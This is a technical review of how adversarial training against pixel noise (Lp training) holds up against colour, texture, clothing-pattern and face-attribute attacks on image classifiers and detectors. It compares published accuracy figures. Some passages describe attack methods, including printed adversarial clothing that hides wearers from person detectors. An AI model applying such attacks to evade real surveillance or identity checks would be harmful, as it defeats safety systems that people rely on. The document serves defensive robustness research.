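On CIFAR-10, hue changes cause the most errors in both ordinary and Lp-trained networks, but Lp training alters their effect relatively little. Brightness and contrast changes cause few errors in the ordinary network and three to five times as many in the L-infinity network. The difference is especially clear on the house numbers in SVHN, because a digit's colour is almost unrelated to which digit it is. There, hue changes make the TRADES network misclassify only 4.0% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Brightness changes make it misclassify 14.9%, compared with 3.4% for the ordinary network.

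The results for random image damage are similar. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much noise, blur, weather effects and digital processing raise a network's error rate, relative to the rise for AlexNet. On ImageNet-100, Lp training reduced the figure for noise from 0.85 to 0.54 with L-infinity and 0.41 with L2. For the weather group, which includes fog, snow and brightness changes, it increased the figure from 0.56 to 0.62 with L-infinity and 0.71 with L2. On CIFAR-10, Lp training hardly changed the weather figure.

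A plausible reason is that pixel noise spoils fine detail, so a network trained to withstand it relies more on broad areas of light and dark, which brightness and contrast edits change. None of these experiments tests this directly.

### Why the two sets of results differ

An obvious explanation is that small recolouring might stay close enough to the Lp bound for Lp training to help, while wide recolouring goes far beyond it.

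Results from both versions of ReColorAdv support this. In the 2019 tests, the RGB version, which could change each channel by at most about 25 intensity levels, left the L-infinity network with 74.9% accuracy and the TRADES network with 81.3%, 3 points below its clean score. The ordinary network fell to 5.9%.

The CIELUV version changes some pixels much more. Its limit of 0.06 allows changes of 6 units in brightness and, by Laidlaw and Feizi's scaling formula, 12 units in U or V, although they give 3 in the text. Zhao and colleagues measured the resulting RGB changes on ImageNet pictures with almost the same limit. The largest change in a picture averaged 64 steps, but the average L2 distance was 18.87, or about 9 steps per channel value when spread over the whole picture. So the attack far exceeds the L-infinity limit in places, but its typical change is close to the 8 steps used in CIFAR-10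 training. The L-infinity network's accuracy under this version was 50.6%, well below its accuracy under the RGB version.

Even so, distance can't be the whole explanation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared five attacks, including ReColorAdv, and found that Lp distances varied enormously between attacks of similar visibility. They concluded that an Lp bound covering all five would have to be huge and would give poor results.

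Two further results don't fit a simple rule that Lp training helps against small pixel changes but not large ones. The saturation edit changes each channel by at most 30% of the difference between the pixel's largest and smallest channel values. For a muted colour with a difference of 40 steps, that is at most 12 steps, yet Lp training gives no benefit against this edit. ACE, the attack that bends a colour curve for each channel, makes large changes, but Lp training still helps. Zhao and colleagues found that ACE reduced accuracy to 7.1% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 16.5% for one trained against L-infinity attacks.

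These cases differ in how finely the attacker can adjust the colours. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results alongside the number of values each attack can tune. The sizes for CIELUV ReColorAdv and ACE are averages of the largest change in each picture, measured on ImageNet. The other sizes are upper limits.

| Attack | Values to tune | Largest channel change, out of 255 | Ordinary | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
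| ReColorAdv, RGB | 46,875 | 25 | 5.9% | 74.9% |
| ReColorAdv, CIELUV | 49,152 | 64 | 3.0% | 50.6% |
| ACE | 192 | 77 to 90 | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Five composite edits | 5 | 255 | 44.2% | 21.3% |
| Hue alone | 1 | 255 | 81.8% | 70.8% |

In the first three rows, the attacker can tune many values, and the ordinary network fails almost completely whatever the size of the change. The L-infinity network's accuracy falls steadily as the changes grow. In the last two rows, the attacker can tune very few values, and the ordinary network stays much more accurate even though the colours can change more. Lp training therefore has less room to improve robustness, and its drawbacks become visible.

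Ordinary networks are extremely sensitive to many small, well-chosen changes, and Lp training reduces this sensitivity. A colour function with thousands of adjustable values can exploit it, and so can a much simpler one. Laidlaw and Feizi's version of ReColorAdv with a separate curve for each RGB channel reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 9.3%. An attacker who can adjust only a single hue angle has far fewer options. Very wide ranges can make up for this, and random hue and saturation shifts succeeded 86.7% of the time, but changes that large are beyond what Lp training can help with.

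This account combines results from papers that used different networks and attack settings. A proper test would vary the size and the fineness of a recolouring separately, against the same pair of networks.

Whether a defender should use Lp training depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who has the classifier's weights and can edit the image file can tune a subtle colour function, and Lp training offers real protection against that. If the attacker can only shine a coloured lamp or use a few sliders in a photo app, the threat is closer to the composite attack. An ordinary network may then be the safer choice, unless the attacker can also add pixel noise.

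### Combining recolouring with other changes

An attacker who can edit the file can change more than colour. Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with L-infinity noise of up to 8/255 and with StAdv, optimizing all the changes at once.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, 2019 | L-infinity training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| L-infinity noise | 30.6% | 53.6% |
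| ReColorAdv + noise | 8.9% | 22.0% |
| ReColorAdv + StAdv | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| All three | 2.2% | 5.7% |

The combined attack fools the TRADES network on some pictures that neither attack fools it on alone. ReColorAdv alone lowers the network's accuracy by 25.2 points, and noise alone lowers it by 30.8. Even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same picture, running them separately would lower accuracy by only 56.0 points, to 28.4%. The combined attack lowers it to 22.0%, so at least 6 in every 100 test pictures withstand each attack alone but not both together. Union accuracy over the separate attacks would count those pictures as safe.

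Adding noise to ReColorAdv also doesn't have to make the images look much worse. Laidlaw and Feizi measured LPIPS distance for various bounds and found that the noise increased it only slightly, and sometimes reduced it.

Hsiung and colleagues' results help explain why combining noise with a hue change is so effective. Against the L-infinity network on ImageNet, noise alone succeeds on 46.3% of the pictures the network initially classified correctly, noise followed by a hue change on 64.6%, and a hue change followed by noise on 72.3%. Adding the noise second is also more damaging with the other four edits. Lp training makes the network resistant to noise around ordinary photographs, but the network loses some of that resistance when the colours are unusual. A tester should therefore recolour first and add noise second, or let the attack learn the order.

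The L-infinity ResNet-50 keeps 3.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all five edits and noise are applied in a learned order. Three L-infinity-trained WideResNets keep 1.5% to 1.7%.

### Lp rankings and newer models

Lp scores are easy to find, and they predict resistance to the recolouring attack ReColorAdv to some extent. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 test, TRADES beat standard L-infinity training under L-infinity attack, by 52.5% to 49.0%, and also under ReColorAdv.

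A model's rank under AutoAttack is at best weakly related to its rank under composite attacks. Hsiung and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and ranked them again under their composite attack. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.36 when the edits came in random order and 0.38 when the attack learned the order, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily arise by chance. The rankings from the two versions of the composite attack correlated even less with each other, at 0.16, so part of the mismatch with AutoAttack may arise because the models have similar scores.

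Results from their three WideResNets suggest that the two goals may conflict. AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures during training, scores highest under AutoAttack with 56.2%, followed by TRADES with 52.5% and FAT, which trains on milder attacks, with 51.5%. The order reverses under the five edits, where FAT scores 9.8%, TRADES 8.1% and AWP 7.9%, compared with 29.9% for an ordinary network of the same design. However, TRADES and AWP are effectively tied there, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

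The Lp training methods in the tables above date from 2017 to 2020, so the figures may not hold for newer models. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy, which should remove most of the disadvantage from mistakes on unaltered images. Its Lp score doesn't show whether it is less sensitive to brightness and contrast.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests robustness on a much wider range of colour edits. It draws hue shifts from the full colour wheel and multiplies saturation and contrast by 0.1 to 1.9 and brightness by 0.3 to 1.7. The saturation and contrast ranges are three times as wide as those Hsiung and colleagues allow. But the edits are random, so the scores aren't comparable with those from an optimized attack.

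Anyone relying on a recent Lp-robust model should run the colour attacks on it and on an ordinary network of the same architecture. Comparing the two networks' clean accuracy will show how much of any gap between them under attack was already there.

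## Testing an Lp-robust model against texture and attribute changes

Lp training gives some protection against optimized texture patterns, but the gain is small on full-size photographs and close to zero for some patterns. The evidence on attribute edits is more limited, and suggests that training on pixel changes helps against the noise that some attribute attacks add, but not against the edit itself.

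### How ImageNet-UA works

ImageNet-UA is the broadest test of texture-like changes, and its rules forbid defenders from training on its attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) provides nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and bases the main score on eight core attacks. The figures below come from the paper's 2023 rewrite.

Each attack has a function $A$ that alters picture $x$ according to a list of adjustable numbers $\delta$, called latent variables:

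$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The function is differentiable, so the attacker can run PGD on $\delta$, with 80 to 100 steps for each core attack on ImageNet. The norm limits the latent variables, not the pixels, so a small $\varepsilon$ can allow pixel changes far outside the usual Lp bounds.

Four of the core attacks resemble a change of texture:

- Wood overlays concentric rings that look like wood grain. The rings come from a sine wave, $\sin(\sqrt{x^2+y^2})$, and the attack adjusts the wave's inputs.
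- Gabor covers the picture with Gabor noise, a pattern built from many small striped patches.
- Glitch imitates a corrupted image file. It greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope overlays randomly coloured polygons, then adjusts their colours and the brightness of their borders.

The other four attacks have little to do with texture. JPEG alters the picture in its compressed form, Elastic warps it, Pixel makes it blocky and Snow adds snowflakes.

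Even the texture-like attacks lay a pattern over the picture rather than give an object a new surface. The eleven attacks outside the core set include Texture, which whitens everything except the edges of objects, and HSV, which runs PGD on hue, saturation and value. Neither counts towards the main score, but both are also worth running if texture or colour is a concern.

The main score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over the eight core attacks:

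$$\text{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A)$$

Each attack has low, medium and high strengths, and "UA2" without a stated strength means medium. For Wood, the limits on $\delta$ are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. Random starting points hardly affect the score. Kaufmann and colleagues checked two ResNet-50 networks over five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less.

They also tested whether people could still name what the attacked pictures showed. Four raters each picked a label from a list or marked the picture as too corrupted, and the majority answer was right on 95.4% of clean pictures and about 91% of attacked ones. Accuracy was above 91% for Wood, Gabor and Kaleidoscope, and lowest for Glitch, at 80.2%. Raters called another 16.0% of the Glitch pictures corrupted or ambiguous, so some of a classifier's errors under Glitch are reasonable.

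### What Lp training gains on ResNet-50

The 2023 results include an ordinary ResNet-50, one trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255 and one trained against L2 changes of 5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 23.9% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
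| L2, 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 19.4% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Both kinds of Lp training lower clean accuracy by more than they raise UA2. L2 training lowers clean accuracy by 20.0 points and raises UA2 by 12.3, and for L-infinity training the changes are 21.6 and 8.4 points. Most of the gain on texture-like attacks comes from Wood and Glitch.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, the L-infinity network averages 10.1% accuracy over the four texture-like attacks and the L2 network averages 8.6%. They recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline for unseen attacks, but these results don't support that advice for texture. The L2 network's lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which it keeps 39.7% accuracy and the L-infinity network keeps 6.9%.

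UA2 is a mean. Union accuracy is far lower, because Kaleidoscope alone limits it to 0.7% for the L-infinity network and 0.3% for the L2 network.

### Optimized and random patterns

Lp training helps only when the attacker optimizes the pattern. The L-infinity network then does best, followed by the L2 network and the ordinary ResNet-50. With random latent variables the order is reversed, and average accuracy over the core attacks is 55.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 43.2% for the L2 network and 40.6% for the L-infinity network.

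The two Lp-trained networks do worse on random patterns because they make more mistakes even on clean images. The ordinary network keeps 73% of its clean accuracy, the L2 network 77% and the L-infinity network 74%, so random patterns don't cause a proportionally larger drop in the Lp-trained networks. In the recolouring tests, by contrast, Lp training made networks more sensitive to brightness and contrast.

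This may also explain why Lp training fails against Kaleidoscope. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, random polygons cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%, although people named 93.0% of the optimized versions correctly. The network fails before the attacker has optimized anything, so resistance to optimized changes can't help much. Gabor noise doesn't fit this explanation. Optimizing it lowers the ordinary network's accuracy from 47.7% to about 1%, yet Lp training hardly improves accuracy against the optimized noise.

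A test with random patterns would therefore rank the networks in the wrong order. It would also be too weak. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their gradient attacks with a random grid search that tried 1,000 variants per picture. Accuracy was 74.1% under the grid search and 7.2% under the gradient attacks.

### Larger bounds, newer networks and more data

Training against larger pixel changes has diminishing returns. Raising the L2 training bound from 1 to 3 increased ResNet-50's UA2 from 6.4% to 12.2% and lowered its clean accuracy by 6.3 points. Raising the bound from 3 to 5 increased UA2 by only 1.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 6.7 points.

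Training with too large an L-infinity bound reduces robustness to other attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) showed this with the first version of the benchmark, which used six attacks, the 100-class ImageNet subset and a score that isn't comparable with UA2. That score peaked at 42.3 for a network trained at 4/255 and fell to 31.8 at 32/255, while the score for L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Only one of the six attacks, Gabor, resembles a texture change, so the decline mostly concerns other kinds of change.

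Newer architectures gain more UA2 from Lp training relative to the clean accuracy they lose. A ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network, reaches 22.3% UA2 and 76.1% clean accuracy when trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255. A ConvNeXt of the same size without Lp training scores 9.7% and 83.8%, so Lp training raises UA2 by 12.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points.

The improvement is uneven across textures:

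| Network, L-infinity 4/255 | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 76.1% | 22.3% | 47.9% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| ViT-base | 76.8% | 25.8% | 47.2% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 19.5% |

Both networks still classify nearly half their pictures correctly under Wood, twice as many as the L-infinity ResNet-50, but they do no better than that model under Glitch. An ordinary Swin-base, another modern design, beats both under Glitch (16.2%) and Gabor (32.0%), although it has no measurable L-infinity robustness. The architectures differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a network can resist some patterns without resisting pixel noise.

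On CIFAR-10, Lp training helps much more. L-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 7.4% to 39.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 86.5%. Adding 50 million generated training images and halving the L-infinity bound to 4/255 raised UA2 to 51.5% and clean accuracy to 92.4%. The extra data probably accounts for much of that gain, but this result combines both changes. The CIFAR-10 version has its own attack settings, so its scores aren't comparable with the ImageNet ones.

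### The tAdv texture attack

tAdv, which borrows texture statistics from another photograph, is closer to a real change of texture. Bhattad and colleagues made tAdv and cAdv pictures that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, then showed them to two larger networks, an ordinary ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one. The table gives the share of pictures that still caused a misclassification. The tAdv settings are the weight on texture and the number of optimization rounds. The cAdv settings are the number of colour clusters that supply hints from the original picture, and more clusters keep the colours closer to the original.

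| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| tAdv, weight 250, 1 round | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| tAdv, weight 250, 3 rounds | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| tAdv, weight 1,000, 1 round | 19.1% | 5.6% |
| tAdv, weight 1,000, 3 rounds | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| cAdv, 1 cluster | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| cAdv, 2 clusters | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| cAdv, 4 clusters | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| cAdv, 8 clusters | 6.5% | 10.0% |

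Adversarial training stops about 70% to 80% of the tAdv attacks that would otherwise succeed, but has no consistent effect on cAdv. The training probably protects the model against the fine noise in tAdv more than against its new texture, and cAdv's smooth patches of colour contain little such noise.

Simple filters did less well. After JPEG compression, 31% to 36% of tAdv images and 38% to 52% of cAdv images still fooled the original ResNet-50, compared with about 12% for two standard pixel attacks. After each colour channel was reduced to 4 bits, 53% to 68% of tAdv images still fooled it.

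All these figures understate the danger, because Bhattad and colleagues never optimized their images against a defended network. Images made for one ordinary network may also transfer more easily to another ordinary network than to an adversarially trained one. This can't fully explain the tAdv result, since cAdv images transferred to both about equally well. But a success rate of 2% to 7% is weak evidence of how often an attacker with the defended network's weights would succeed.

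### Optimized textures on clothing

Tests on object detectors, rather than classifiers, show how large the difference can be. A detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Its usual score, average precision (AP), rises as it finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimized patterns for a shirt and trousers that hide the wearer from a person detector. They rendered the clothes on a 3D model of a person, placed the model in front of photographed backgrounds and adjusted the patterns by gradient steps. One target was a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN detector that had been adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255.

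| Pattern on the clothes | Ordinary detector, AP | L-infinity-trained detector, AP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| Optimized against the ordinary detector | 0.03% | 62.7% |
| Optimized against the L-infinity-trained detector | 4.4% | 6.0% |

The L-infinity-trained detector appears robust until the attacker optimizes the pattern against it. A second detector, FCOS, gave almost the same result, with 5.2% AP under an adaptive attack.

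The researchers then printed the patterns on real clothes and filmed two people turning in a circle. Clothes designed to fool the ordinary detector hid the wearer from the L-infinity-trained one in only 5.5% of frames, but clothes designed to fool the L-infinity-trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.6%. A single outfit, optimized against three detectors at once, succeeded in 96.1% of frames against the ordinary detector and 64.8% against the L-infinity-trained one. It succeeded more often still against the other eight defenses in the study, so L-infinity training was the best defense tested, although all of them performed poorly.

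Later work has kept L-infinity training as one part of a defense. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of change to each training picture. The first is a patch placed at a random position on each object and divided into squares, with large changes allowed in the half of the squares where the gradient is strongest. The second is faint noise of up to 4/255 across the whole picture. Training on patches alone gave poor robustness to clothing textures, which cover a much larger area, and doubling the patch size made training collapse. The faint noise covers the whole object without hiding it.

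The resulting Faster R-CNN reached 60.2% AP against AdvTexture, which repeats a pattern across the clothes, and 56.4% against AdvCaT, which makes the pattern look like camouflage. Li and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but both attacks restrict the pattern more than the 2025 clothing study did, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its 6.0%.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter in front of an L-infinity-trained detector. The filter converts the image to greyscale and uses a wavelet transform to measure how much detail each area has at several scales. It then blurs any area where the detail exceeds a threshold, because adversarial patches and textures had much more detail than ordinary areas at most scales. An attacker who knows about the filter can use a fainter pattern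 to stay below the threshold, but L-infinity training is meant to handle faint patterns. The combination improved average precision by 21.73% over earlier defenses under adaptive attacks.

### Attribute edits

The most direct evidence on attribute changes comes from *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, September 2026), which tested face recognition systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker edits one photograph so that the system rejects a genuine match. Robust accuracy is the share of genuine matches that the system still accepts after the edit.

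The tests used two attacks. BoundStyle edits the face inside StyleGAN3, a generative model of faces, and mainly changes age, lighting, pose and face shape. DiffPrivate edits the face with a diffusion model, but it also adds pixel noise that people can't see.

Shapira and colleagues trained one network on BoundStyle edits alone and another on the same edits plus L-infinity noise of up to 24/255. Comparing the two shows what training on the noise adds. The table covers 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs.

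| Attack and strength | Without pixel training | With pixel training |
|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Pixel training changes accuracy under BoundStyle by about one point in either direction, which is only two or three of the 216 pairs. Under DiffPrivate, it raises accuracy by up to 9.3 points, or about 20 pairs, but makes almost no difference at strengths below 4.

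The contrast suggests that pixel training resists DiffPrivate's noise but not its changes to the face. Two other results support this. Filters that mainly remove fine noise, such as JPEG compression, raised an undefended network's accuracy by up to 31.5 points under DiffPrivate but by at most 6.0 under BoundStyle. DiffPrivate's changes also contain more fine detail than BoundStyle's. A tester who used only DiffPrivate could wrongly conclude that an Lp-robust model resists attribute edits.

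However, Shapira and colleagues didn't test a network trained on pixel noise alone. Both networks in the experiment had already trained on BoundStyle edits, which may have given them whatever protection pixel training could offer. The closest alternative they tested was DOA, which trains on faces with adversarial patches. On LFW, DOA raised a ResNet's accuracy from 41.7% to 54.6% under DiffPrivate at strength 5 but lowered it from 39.5% to 35.4% under BoundStyle at strength 3. The pattern is similar, but DOA isn't Lp training because a patch changes a small area strongly.

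The stronger edits also leave many viewers unable to recognise the person. In a study with 181 participants, people judged about 85% of unedited pairs correctly. They recognised the same person in 64.8% of pairs at BoundStyle's lowest strength and 33.2% at its highest. At every strength, all seven undefended networks accepted a larger share of LFW pairs than the participants did, though the participants saw a mix of LFW and another collection and had no fixed false-alarm rate. Low accuracy at strength 3 is therefore weak evidence that a network misses something people can see. A fair test of an Lp-robust face model would use milder edits and count only the pairs that people still match.

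## Adversarial training against colour attacks

The most direct way to protect a classifier against a colour attack is to run that attack during training. This works well against the attack itself, and for mild recolouring it lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. But the protection seldom extends far beyond the edits used in training, so researchers have also tried training on several kinds of edit together and extending already trained models to handle new kinds.

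### Training on ReColorAdv alone

Training alternates between attacking the model and updating its weights, as in Lp adversarial training, but the attack searches for the bounded colour function that raises the loss most.

The first attempt, by Laidlaw and Feizi in 2019, had disappointing results. They took a ResNet-32 already trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 50 more epochs, or passes through the data. Half of each batch was clean and half was recoloured, with 100 attack steps per recoloured picture. The network kept 45.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv, less than the 50.6% of a network trained only on L-infinity noise. The extra training on recoloured pictures also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92.2% to 88.7%.

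A year later, Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results with a larger network, ResNet-50, and only 10 attack steps per training image. The table shows the 2020 accuracies.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
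| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training against colour attacks hardly changes clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100 it raises clean accuracy by a point, whereas L-infinity training lowered it by 7.4 points. One possible reason is that lighting and camera settings already shift the colours of ordinary photographs slightly, so training on recoloured pictures may also help with clean ones.

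ReColorAdv training gives almost no protection against L-infinity pixel noise, although L-infinity training gives substantial protection against ReColorAdv. No colour function can produce such noise, so it never appears in the training images. An attacker who can edit the image file can therefore switch to an Lp attack.

Training on larger colour changes than the attacker is expected to use improves accuracy under colour attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the ReColorAdv bound in training and tested at the original bound, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the attack rose from 65.0% to 81.2%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, to 92.0%, but accuracy under L-infinity attack was still just 12.5%.

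In *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2020) found that training on randomly recoloured pictures protects a classifier much less than training on optimized attacks. Their attack optimizes a small matrix that multiplies each pixel's RGB values, an offset added to the result, and slight changes to the picture's geometry. They tested retrained networks on attacked pictures that had fooled a CIFAR-10 network by a wide margin. Accuracy was 29.4% after retraining on the original data alone, 30.6% with randomly recoloured pictures added, and 50.9% with optimized ones added. None of the test pictures was optimized against the retrained networks, so all three figures are probably too high.

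### How generalized adversarial training works

Generalized adversarial training (GAT), which Hsiung and colleagues introduced, trains on the composite attack, with its much wider colour changes. It also includes L-infinity noise, so the network doesn't give up its Lp robustness entirely. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a network that already resists L-infinity noise.
2. For each batch, put six changes in order: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. One version, GAT-f, shuffles them at random, while GAT-fs learns a damaging order.
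3. Optimize each change in turn with seven gradient steps. Apply all six, even if the network already fails after the first.
4. Update the weights on the finished pictures, using the same loss as ordinary adversarial training, and move to the next batch.

The starting point matters because training from scratch on so many changes was unstable. Hsiung and colleagues also tried the TRADES loss for the last step, but it gave lower robust accuracy than the standard loss.

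Building the attack takes 42 gradient steps per batch, compared with 7 to 10 in typical L-infinity training. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-50 on eight Nvidia V100 processors took about 16 hours with random order and 28 hours with learned order. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 of these processors, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours, excluding the time to train the initial L-infinity network. Hsiung and colleagues used only random order on ImageNet to save time.

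The 2023 results for ResNet-50 are below. The attack learns the order of the edits in both composite columns.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Five edits | Five edits + noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT-f | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT-fs | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
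| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet | GAT-f | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 20.9% |

GAT triples the L-infinity network's accuracy under the five edits on CIFAR-10 and quadruples it on ImageNet, but it lowers accuracy by 7 to 11 points under AutoAttack and by 2 to 5 points on clean pictures. Learning the attack order adds three points against the edits with noise. Against the edits alone it adds almost nothing, and on a WideResNet random order was slightly better. Random order is the sensible default for a defender with limited computing power.

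GAT reduces clean accuracy less when the label depends little on colour. On the house numbers in SVHN, a WideResNet trained with GAT-fs scored 93.6% on clean pictures and 83.7% under the five edits, while the ordinary network scored 95.4% and 68.7%.

Random edits can provide much of the gain from training on optimized colour attacks. Hsiung and colleagues applied random edits in random order to the CIFAR-10 training images, then ran regular adversarial training on the edited images. Starting from a TRADES network, this raised accuracy under the five edits from 8.1% to 47.5%, closing about two thirds of the gap to GAT-f's 67.8% on the same architecture. It also kept clean accuracy at 85.4%, two points above GAT-f. Starting from an ordinary network, the same training reached only 28.5% under the five edits, so random edits seem to need a robust starting network.

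### Comparing GAT with an ordinary network

Against hue changes alone, GAT only equals the ordinary ImageNet network, which is 16.1 points more accurate on clean pictures. The other edits make the comparison worse for GAT, as Hsiung and colleagues' results for single edits show:

| Edit on ImageNet | Ordinary: accuracy | GAT-f: accuracy | Ordinary: correct pictures lost | GAT-f: correct pictures lost |
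|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% | 34.3% | 17.7% |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 58.1% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Rotation | 68.2% | 56.5% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Contrast | 71.8% | 58.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

GAT does make the network more stable. Among the images each network first classifies correctly, the hue attack causes errors on about half as large a share for the GAT network as for the ordinary one. The GAT network also keeps 20.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for the ordinary network.

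Both points are true, but they don't settle which network to use. Wrong labels harm people who rely on the classifier, whether or not an attacker caused them. If the only threat is a single edit, the ordinary network is at least as accurate under attack and far more accurate when there is no attack. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 results also support using the ordinary network, which reaches 81.8% under the hue attack, compared with 81.2% for GAT-f. If the only threat is noise, the plain L-infinity network does better than GAT and needs no further training.

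GAT's benefits outweigh its drawbacks when an attacker can combine edits. Its lead over the ordinary ImageNet network is 2.4 points when the attack combines hue and saturation, 11.1 points when rotation is added, and about 18 points with all five edits.

The choice of network also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker applies all five edits to some of the pictures a classifier receives. On the figures above, the ordinary ImageNet network makes fewer errors overall until about 47% of the pictures are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network makes fewer errors than GAT-fs until the share reaches about 37%. Where one successful attack could do serious harm, as in a face check at a secure door, accuracy under attack should count for more than it does in this calculation.

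GAT-f often does worse than the L-infinity network when an attack combines noise with a single edit. In Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a hue change followed by noise fooled GAT-f on 60.9% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, against 72.3% for the L-infinity network. With contrast instead of hue, the rates were 64.2% for GAT-f and 58.2% for the L-infinity network. GAT-f also did worse with saturation or brightness before the noise, and about the same with rotation. Its lower robustness to noise apparently outweighs its greater resistance to these milder edits.

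### Training on several attacks at once

GAT applies its six changes to the same picture. A defender can instead treat each attack as separate and decide how to divide training between them. There are three common schemes, written here for a set of $K$ attacks, with $L_k$ as the loss under attack $k$:

$$L_{\text{random}}=L_k\;\text{for a randomly drawn }k,\qquad L_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,\qquad L_{\text{maximum}}=\max_{k}L_k$$

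The random scheme runs one attack per batch, so it takes about as long as training on one attack. The average and maximum schemes run all $K$ attacks on every picture, which multiplies the training time by roughly $K$. The maximum scheme trains on whichever attack does the most damage to each picture, and union accuracy assumes an attacker who chooses attacks the same way.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the schemes on CIFAR-10 in 2020, training on L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

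| Scheme | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.2% | 46.9% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Average | 86.8% | 64.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Maximum | 84.0% | 63.8% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 21.4% |

Training on several attacks at once with the average or maximum scheme kept accuracy under ReColorAdv within about a point of the 65.0% that training on ReColorAdv alone gave, though clean accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower. The random scheme did badly, and the network hardly learned to resist StAdv. On ImageNet-100, where the other schemes would have taken too long, the random scheme gave 0.9% union accuracy and 32.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv, worse than L-infinity training alone.

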